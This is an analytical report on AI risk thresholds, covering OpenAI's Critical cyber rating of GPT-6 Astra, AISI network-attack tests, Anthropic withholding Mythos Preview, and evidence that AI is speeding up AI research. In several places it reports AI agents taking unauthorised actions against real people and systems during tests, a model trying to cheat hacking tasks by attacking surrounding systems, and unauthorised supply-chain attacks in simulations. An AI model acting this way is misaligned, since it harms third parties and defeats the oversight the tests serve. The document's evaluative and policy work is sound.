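D is the harm that the safeguards would prevent, minus the burden they impose. Suppose that burden is 1 unit and a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. If the safeguards would prevent all of the harm, D is 99 and the line is 1%. If they would prevent only half, D is 49 and the line is 2%. Weak safeguards are therefore harder to justify than strong ones that impose the same burden.

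"Act unless danger is ruled out" and "act once danger is shown" both apply this rule, with different probability thresholds. A developer with a 1% threshold acts unless its tests push the probability of danger below 1%. A developer that waits to act until it is 95% sure of danger behaves as though a needless precaution were 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That ratio may suit a journal deciding whether to announce a discovery, but few people would defend it when the danger is an attack that could kill thousands.

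The two settings often lead to different decisions on the same evidence. In the earlier example, 95% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones passed a hard test, so a pass raised the probability of danger from 10% to 68%. That is far above a 1% threshold but well below a 95% one.

### When another test is worth the wait

More testing helps a developer decide only if some result would change what it does. Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 1%, and it currently estimates that probability at 10%. On the easy test, which 60% of safe models pass, even a failure leaves the probability at 1.4%. The developer would add safeguards whatever the result, so the easy test doesn't help with this decision. Failing the hard test lowers the probability to 0.6%, and the developer could then leave the safeguards out.

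Without the hard test, the developer adds safeguards and wastes C nine times in ten, an average loss of 0.9C. With it, the developer wastes C only on safe models that pass, an average loss of 0.045C, but leaves dangerous models that fail without safeguards, an average loss of about 0.5C. The test therefore saves about 0.36C on average. If running it costs more than that, including the delay, the developer should skip it.

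| Probability of danger before the test | Best choice without the test | Average saving from the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do nothing | 0.04C |
| 1% | Either | 0.89C |
| 10% | Add safeguards | 0.36C |
| 20% | Add safeguards | None |

The test is most useful when the developer is close to its line. At 20%, even a failure would leave the probability above 1%.

These savings apply only to a model that can do no harm while the developer tests it. But people may already be using the model without safeguards. If the harm would build up evenly over a year and the chance of danger is 10%, each month of use does about 0.8C of harm on average, more than twice what the test could save. In that case, it is better to add safeguards first and use the test to decide whether to remove them.

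A test can also cause harm. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. UK AISI disclosed that during one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Developers should weigh that risk when deciding whether to run another test.

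### Where the rule stops helping

Because the rule's inputs are uncertain, it can show which disagreements affect the decision but can't settle them. Suppose one analyst puts the probability of danger at 0.5% and another at 20%, while estimates of D range from 9 to 999 times C. The threshold for acting then ranges from 10% down to 0.1%. The analyst at 20% should act under every estimate of D, but the analyst at 0.5% should act only under the higher ones.

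A developer may also leave out losses that fall on other people. If D is 99 times C but the developer would bear only a tenth of D, counting only its own losses raises the threshold from 1% to about 9%. This is another reason for somebody else to decide how much risk is tolerable.

Part of the dispute disappears if the developer can choose among several measures. Suppose any one of three would prevent 1,000 units of harm from a dangerous model. Closer monitoring has a downside of 1 unit, limiting access 20, and withholding the model 250. The thresholds for using them are then a 0.1%, 2% and 25% probability that the model is dangerous. Someone who puts that probability at 3% and someone who puts it at 20% could agree to limit access but not to withhold the model.

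### OpenAI acts before it knows

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests run over the previous few days and experts' assessments. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High".

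A model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about), whatever their severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved. The second is to plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

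OpenAI did not wait for a firmer answer before pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the weights. OpenAI also monitored Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and testing.

This pause was separate from the two-week halt to some frontier training after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

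"Cannot rule out" conveys little about how likely OpenAI thought the danger was. A developer with a 1% line could use the phrase for a probability of 2% or 60%. OpenAI published neither a probability nor an estimate of the losses on each side. But it tightened security first and gathered more evidence afterwards, which matches the order in the rule for cases where exposure is very harmful.

### What the further evidence showed

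By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). The most striking result was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the score may be too high because Astra's training data may have included some of these flaws. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that.

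OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, so memory could not explain all of its lead. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Both sets mainly test whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone else has found, which is only half of the flaw-finding condition. The expert assessments also tested whether Astra could find flaws itself. OpenAI's specialists set it to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours and the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which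 took another 12 hours.

Those are two hardened systems, and the condition requires many. Other tests covered more systems but easier ones. On an internal set of 22 software targets, nearly all with previously unknown flaws, Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Irregular gave the models 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target.

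Evidence on the whole-attack condition was weaker. Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was no better than Sol at avoiding detection, succeeding on about half of the tasks that tested this.

| Evidence | Condition it bears on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 41 known flaws | Flaw-finding, but only the exploiting half | Astra may have remembered the answers |
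| 20 recent flaws | Flaw-finding, mostly the exploiting half | All in one browser component |
| Browser and operating system | Flaw-finding, both halves | Only two systems |
| 22 internal targets | Flaw-finding, both halves | Less than half solved |
| 226 outside challenges | Flaw-finding, across many products | No success on fully hardened targets |
| Ten attack scenarios | Whole attack | Does not show that the strategies were novel |

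OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra had met. It wrote in its summary that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This follows the flaw-finding condition but is slightly looser, since a model that doesn't need guidance at every step may still need some human help. No single result showed Astra exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, so OpenAI had to combine success on two very well-protected products with success on many less protected ones. That is a reasonable basis for precaution, though a strict reader could still doubt that Astra met the condition as worded.

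The extra 25 days of testing were worthwhile because they could have changed the outcome. If Astra had failed on the recent flaws and on the two hardened systems, OpenAI might have released it with the safeguards it already used for "High" models. Instead, it kept the stricter measures.

### Release with stronger safeguards

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its safeguards had to protect against attackers misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on automated filters to catch what the refusals missed, along with monitors that read the model's reasoning and could stop its work.

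OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company admitted the limits would also stop some businesses and agencies from fixing their own weaknesses. C should include these losses.

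### Evidence from the British test networks

AISI's 2026 results on simulated networks come from outside the companies and bear mainly on the whole-attack condition.

| Reported | Network | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
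| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 runs that finished |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test that represents a small, weakly defended company. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack networks like this one, but that the test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version did better a month later. With ten runs each, luck alone could explain the rise from three completions to six. It could also explain the first completions of Cooling Tower, because a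 model that fails ten times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 26%.

AISI then built harder networks. One of them, Zero Energy, took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, unlike The Last Ones. Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tried them. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before.

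Twelve successes in 12 runs give a lower limit of 78% on the true success rate, using the same calculation that earlier set an upper limit after repeated failures. The attack is also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. They fill much of the gap in the September evidence, because the models carried out a complete attack on a hardened network and had to find the route themselves. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A real company's defenders might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. The results support the rating of the models' ability, but they don't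 show how often someone using the public version could get into a real company.

They also show that a reassuring result can quickly become outdated. In April, AISI could not tell whether the best model could attack a well-defended network. By December, two models had taken over a hardened network, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

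In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, a stronger precaution than releasing it to the public with limits on its cyber abilities. It did this through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and offered up to $100 million in free use.

This restriction kept ordinary users from using the model at all, even for tasks unrelated to security, but it meant Anthropic did not have to rely on filters that the public might get around. Restricting access makes sense for a developer that does not yet trust its filters. Anthropic released a version with more safeguards in June.

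Restricting access also gives defenders time, but how much depends on what others release. UK AISI found in July that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, a comparable model could become available to anyone between August and November. UK AISI cautions that the finding does not show whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

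### The objection that precaution costs too much

Withholding a cyber tool can cause harm, because defenders need it to find their weaknesses before attackers do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. If a restriction leads to break-ins that defenders would have prevented, C includes damage of the same kind as D, and the threshold for acting rises. If D is nine times C instead of 99 times, a developer needs a 10% chance of danger before it acts, instead of 1%.

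The best answer to this objection is to give defenders access first, as both companies did. This lowers C without giving attackers the same help. Martin reports a senior NCSC official's argument that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, which is some reason to expect the head start to matter.

Critics can also point out that the feared wave of attacks was slow to come. In late September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Then in November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

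Neither report shows whether the precautions were needed. We would expect a quiet summer if the restrictions worked, but also if the danger was small. The autumn attacks did not depend on the abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic had restricted, so they are not evidence that the restrictions failed. They do show that a developer should not count all AI-assisted attacks in D, because restricting one model prevents only the attacks that criminals could not carry out with another model.

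Anthropic used a related argument when it dropped its promise to pause. In a policy passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards. Under the rule, a pause by one company is a large sacrifice that may prevent little harm. The argument is weaker against what OpenAI did in August, because securing its own internal work prevented accidents with its own model whatever its rivals did.

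### The objection that it is publicity

A company that calls its product too dangerous to release also advertises the product's power. Sceptics made this complaint about Mythos Preview. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, emphasised that AISI's April test could not show whether the model threatened well-defended systems.

Epoch AI compared the claim with the public evidence. On an index built from about 15 cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in exploiting known flaws was clear. The comparisons that found it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used scores from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or from tests that both models had nearly saturated.

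The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, but could not establish a large jump in every cyber skill.

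A company's commercial motive is a reason to check its claim, but not to assume the claim is false. A claim that a company "cannot rule out" danger needs more checking than most because it is hard to prove wrong. OpenAI's August statement would still have been true if later tests had found Astra harmless. The September rating could more easily have been proved wrong because outsiders could test it, and AISI's results in December supported it.

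### Did the line bind?

OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model had crossed Critical, its highest cyber threshold. A danger threshold marks the point at which a model needs strong safeguards, and OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards reduce the risk enough. A critic might say the threshold did not restrain the company at all, but that is true only if OpenAI would have acted the same way without it or if the safeguards were inadequate.

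OpenAI does seem to have acted differently. It paused internal work, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and kept the strongest cyber features from most users. Axios suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. The July break-in would probably have led to some of these changes even without the threshold.

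Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. An internal advisory group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided, based on a safeguards report that the company published only in summary. OpenAI did not announce beforehand what safeguard failure rate would lead it to hold the model back. Without that number, outsiders can see that the threshold delayed the release but can't tell whether it could have stopped it.

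The evidence on whether Astra takes unauthorised actions is mixed. OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks with a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Astra never tried to, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had tried in 56% of tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's previous models had.

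## Has AI passed the warning threshold for speeding up its own development?

AISI could check OpenAI's rating of Astra by running the model on a test network. Outsiders have no such test for a model's effect on AI research, because the effect appears in how fast a company's later models improve, and most of the evidence stays inside the company. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its own warning threshold for this effect. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the pace of Anthropic's research can meet the threshold even if no single model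 does.

### The feedback loop and the threshold

AI developers already use models to write code, set up experiments and analyse results. If a model speeds up that work, its successor arrives sooner, and if the successor is better at research, the next model arrives sooner still. Suppose an advance that used to take a company 12 months now takes six. If the speedup happens only once, each later advance also takes six months. If every advance halves the time needed for the next, the company makes three in 10.5 months (6 + 3 + 1.5), and the people who test models and build safeguards have less time at each step.

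*Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, lists fields besides AI, including energy, robotics and weapons, in which very fast research could threaten international security. AI research is the field where progress also speeds up further progress.

Anthropic has changed how it defines the threshold. Under its 2025 policy, the test was whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By the time Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, the policy had two conditions, either of which was enough. The August 2026 risk report is based on a later version, which took effect on 8 July, according to Anthropic's list of versions. In that version, a model meets the replacement condition if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is much harder than replacing a beginner. The pace condition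 is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in one year that would otherwise take two.

Anthropic compares this pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that only hired more people or bought more chips would not qualify. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

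The pace condition can be met while people still do the most important research, so it gives earlier warning than the replacement condition. But to check it, testers have to measure a whole company's progress and work out what caused it. They cannot just give a model a task and mark the answer.

### Asking the staff

By late 2025, Anthropic's own AI research tests had almost stopped being informative. *wunan's Shortform* reproduces a thread by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk about the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The model was close to saturating all of these tests, and heavy users reported that it multiplied their output by a median of two and a mean of more than three. Wijk suspected that the users' figures were inflated, but he saw very little evidence in the card to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon.

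For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the tests were saturated and Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The question was still whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and five of the 16 at first gave answers that did not rule this out. If the 16 were a random sample of the company's researchers, the share who would have given such an answer could be from 11% to 59%. Following up with people who may have misread a question is reasonable, but a company that rechecks only the worrying answers will correct only the mistakes that overstate the model's ability.

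METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". A more basic fault was that the argument focused on full automation and left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before then.

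METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's original evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case depended substantially on unpublished evidence.

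Larger surveys are also limited, because people can judge their speed more easily than the value of their work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted that it would do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

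An experiment could replace these impressions with measurements, but only if people are willing to work without AI. In a study of software developers, METR (2026) found that some participants avoided submitting tasks that they would hate to do without AI. One compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taxis. If developers leave out the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will understate the gain. METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, in which more participants might follow the rules.

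### A steeper line

Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a different kind of evidence. The company tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. Averaging percentages would not work, because a model that had taken only hard tests would look weak. The index instead estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every test, choosing the numbers that best reproduce all the results together. In its basic form,

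expected score on a test = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. When an old test saturates, a harder one can take over, provided that some models have taken both.

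To calculate the slope ratio, an analyst plots the models' ability against their release dates, picks a breakpoint, fits one line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, gives the following figures in index points per year.

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
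|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The higher ratio depends almost entirely on one new model. On Anthropic's graph, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview, two months later, scored about 161. A straight line between those two points rises by about 48 points a year, roughly three times the old slope. An analyst can therefore get a ratio of about three or one above four from the same two months, depending on how they draw the line.

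### Anthropic's reasons for saying no

Anthropic did not count this rise as a crossing, and gave four reasons in the model's system card. It said human researchers had made the gains it could identify, with little help from the weaker models of the time. Outsiders could not check this, because Anthropic kept the research secret. The jump could also plausibly have come from the model's size, without AI doing research. Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of larger models, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the extra computing power may have raised its score temporarily. The same analysis warns that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make the jump look bigger than it was.

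Anthropic also argued that the slope measures past progress, while the threshold concerns how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on its successors. The model's score reflects research done before it existed, so it cannot show that future effect. This is a good reason not to treat a steep slope as proof that the threshold was crossed, but by the same logic, a normal slope would not have been proof of safety. Anthropic needed to look at the models its staff built with Mythos Preview, and outsiders saw no scores for most of those until November.

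Another reason was that staff had credited the model with major discoveries that looked smaller on closer inspection. This is useful evidence about the replacement condition, since a model that cannot make discoveries is unlikely to replace senior scientists. It is much weaker evidence about pace, because thousands of small improvements could double a company's speed without any major discovery.

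Anthropic's remaining reason was quantitative. Staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold, and Anthropic argued that this would yield less than a doubling of progress. In November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, set out assumptions that allow a rough check. Part of AI progress comes from using more computing power in training, and faster researchers do not increase that part. The rest comes from better methods, which depend about equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If experiments do not speed up, making researchers L times faster speeds up the discovery of methods by only the square root of L. Then

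overall speed-up = (1 − s) + s × √L

where s is the share of normal progress that comes from better methods.

| Researchers' speed-up | Overall speed-up if half of progress comes from methods | Overall speed-up if two thirds does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 9 times | 2.0 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

On these assumptions, Anthropic was right that a fourfold gain falls short. But the conclusion depends on how much experiments hold researchers back. If labour mattered more, so that the discovery of methods sped up by L to the power 0.7, a fourfold gain would take the last column to 2.1 times. Even under the original assumptions, the margin was small, because progress doubles when researchers' productivity rises by a factor of 6.25 to 9, which is only about 1.6 to 2.3 times the fourfold gain.

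The fourfold estimate is itself doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up to have its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. According to the post, a gain that large is very unlikely. If that is right, Anthropic's verdict was less likely to be wrong than its own arithmetic implied.

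The amount of code Anthropic produces is also inconclusive evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) applied several economic models to the figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That result assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it.

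### Just under two

Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to 15 July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of it. Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought AI had since become a key reason the faster pace had continued.

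METR also saw a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Although 1.97 is less than two, no measurement in this field is precise enough to distinguish them, so "about two" would have been more informative.

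On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. The risk could be low even if the models had crossed the threshold, because it is only a warning threshold. The disagreement is about whether it had already been crossed in July, and nearly four more months had passed by the time METR's review appeared. If Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, that was more than seven months' worth of progress at the old pace.

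### What METR found inside

METR published a second document on the same day, about Anthropic's position in October. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and interviewed researchers, but they did not try the unreleased models themselves. One of the most useful facts about each model was the date most Anthropic employees got access to it, because a model can speed up research long before the public sees it.

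Most of the team concluded that, on "well-specified tasks", Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer or a language model can grade. The figures below compare the newer pace with the older one.

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit to the index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
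| Other assumptions about how hard the tests are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The assumption about difficulty matters because points near the top of the index may stand for smaller improvements than points lower down, which would make progress at the top look faster than it is. For example, if each point in the recent range were worth 30% less than an earlier one, a slope of 28.8 points a year would be equivalent to about 20, only 1.3 times the old slope of 15.5. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the results about equally well.

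The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. Anthropic may have had a slow spell before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger. If its normal pace without AI was really 18 points a year instead of 15.5, a slope of 28.8 is a speed-up of 1.6, not 1.9. Under its policy, Anthropic also compares the current pace with the fastest pace it sustained without AI, which partly guards against this problem.

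METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other companies speed up their own AI development. METR also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the debate, though it would have let others take part. Without it, readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

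### How much of it is due to AI?

Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) for the Associated Press that METR had confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, which supports Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. By October 2026, however, METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. But Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

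The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. On Cotra's assumptions, that is more than enough to double overall progress. But in METR's survey, three times the speed meant only 1.4 to 2 times the value. If the poll answers exaggerate value as much, the real gain would be about 6 to 8 times. With half of progress coming from methods, the formula then gives an overall speed-up of 1.7 to 1.9 times, just short of the threshold.

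Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Progress would have used up the easier ideas faster than usual, so researchers would need a growing speed-up just to sustain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the current speed-up was tenfold. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

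The record also fits the more modest explanation that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. If Anthropic's later speed-up had the same cause, its pace should have been steady since then, which roughly matches the public scores.

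dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that another combination fits quite well, with a single jump when Mythos arrived and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. METR had already argued against a jump on its own, because newer unreleased models kept to the faster trend. A jump combined with a moderate speed-up is harder to rule out, and it would leave the lasting change in pace below a doubling.

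If the threshold requires an observed doubling, AI is therefore about as likely as not to have crossed it by October on METR's evidence, since the best estimate is almost exactly two and the plausible range extends well above and below that. The threshold also covers an expected doubling, for which the case is stronger. METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding progress back. It understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might soon change.

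### Anthropic changes its answer

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its filings had to warn investors about risks. Zinner compared three versions of the same passage. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

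The admission about the past matters to anyone relying on this threshold as an alarm. Suppose progress doubles from 15.5 index points a year to 31, and an analyst needs to see a gap of four points from the old trend to be confident the change is real. The gap grows by 1.3 points a month, so it takes about three months to reach four points. The scores also reflect research that staff finished before each model was ready, which adds to the delay. Allowing the threshold to count as crossed based on expectation is a sensible response to this problem, and a warning should err on the side of being early.

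It also makes the decision hard to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when. METR saw forecasts of how a future model would score but could not discuss them because of Anthropic's redactions. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic judged that the model was far from replacing its researchers, so the decision must be based on the pace of AI development.

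Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for signs of bad behaviour by people or models, which its policy calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, and better internal testing of its safeguards. The policy's more demanding recommendations apply to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

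When the new policy appeared, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised this approach in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as a plan of action and not a set of commitments. Mowshowitz saw little in it likely to bind the company and thought it did not reflect the risks of automated research. The November crossing strengthens that criticism, because a warning threshold is meant to ensure that the next steps are ready, yet Anthropic announced no pause and was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

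Zvi Mowshowitz also complained about delay, remarking that a report covering events only up to a month before publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now left out a long period. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some power over the company, could have requested an external review of the report but had not done so. After METR's assessment, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions, and supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. He was surprised only that others were surprised, since Anthropic's system cards had already estimated speed-ups of at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7 times.

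Those rising estimates may reflect continuing acceleration, but they don't establish it. Mowshowitz attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to including newer internal models. Adding data can raise the estimate of a slope even if the slope itself hasn't changed.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets one threshold for self-improvement lower than Anthropic's and one higher. A model reaches "High" if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This threshold measures help to individuals, so a model could reach it with little change in the company's overall pace. A model reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

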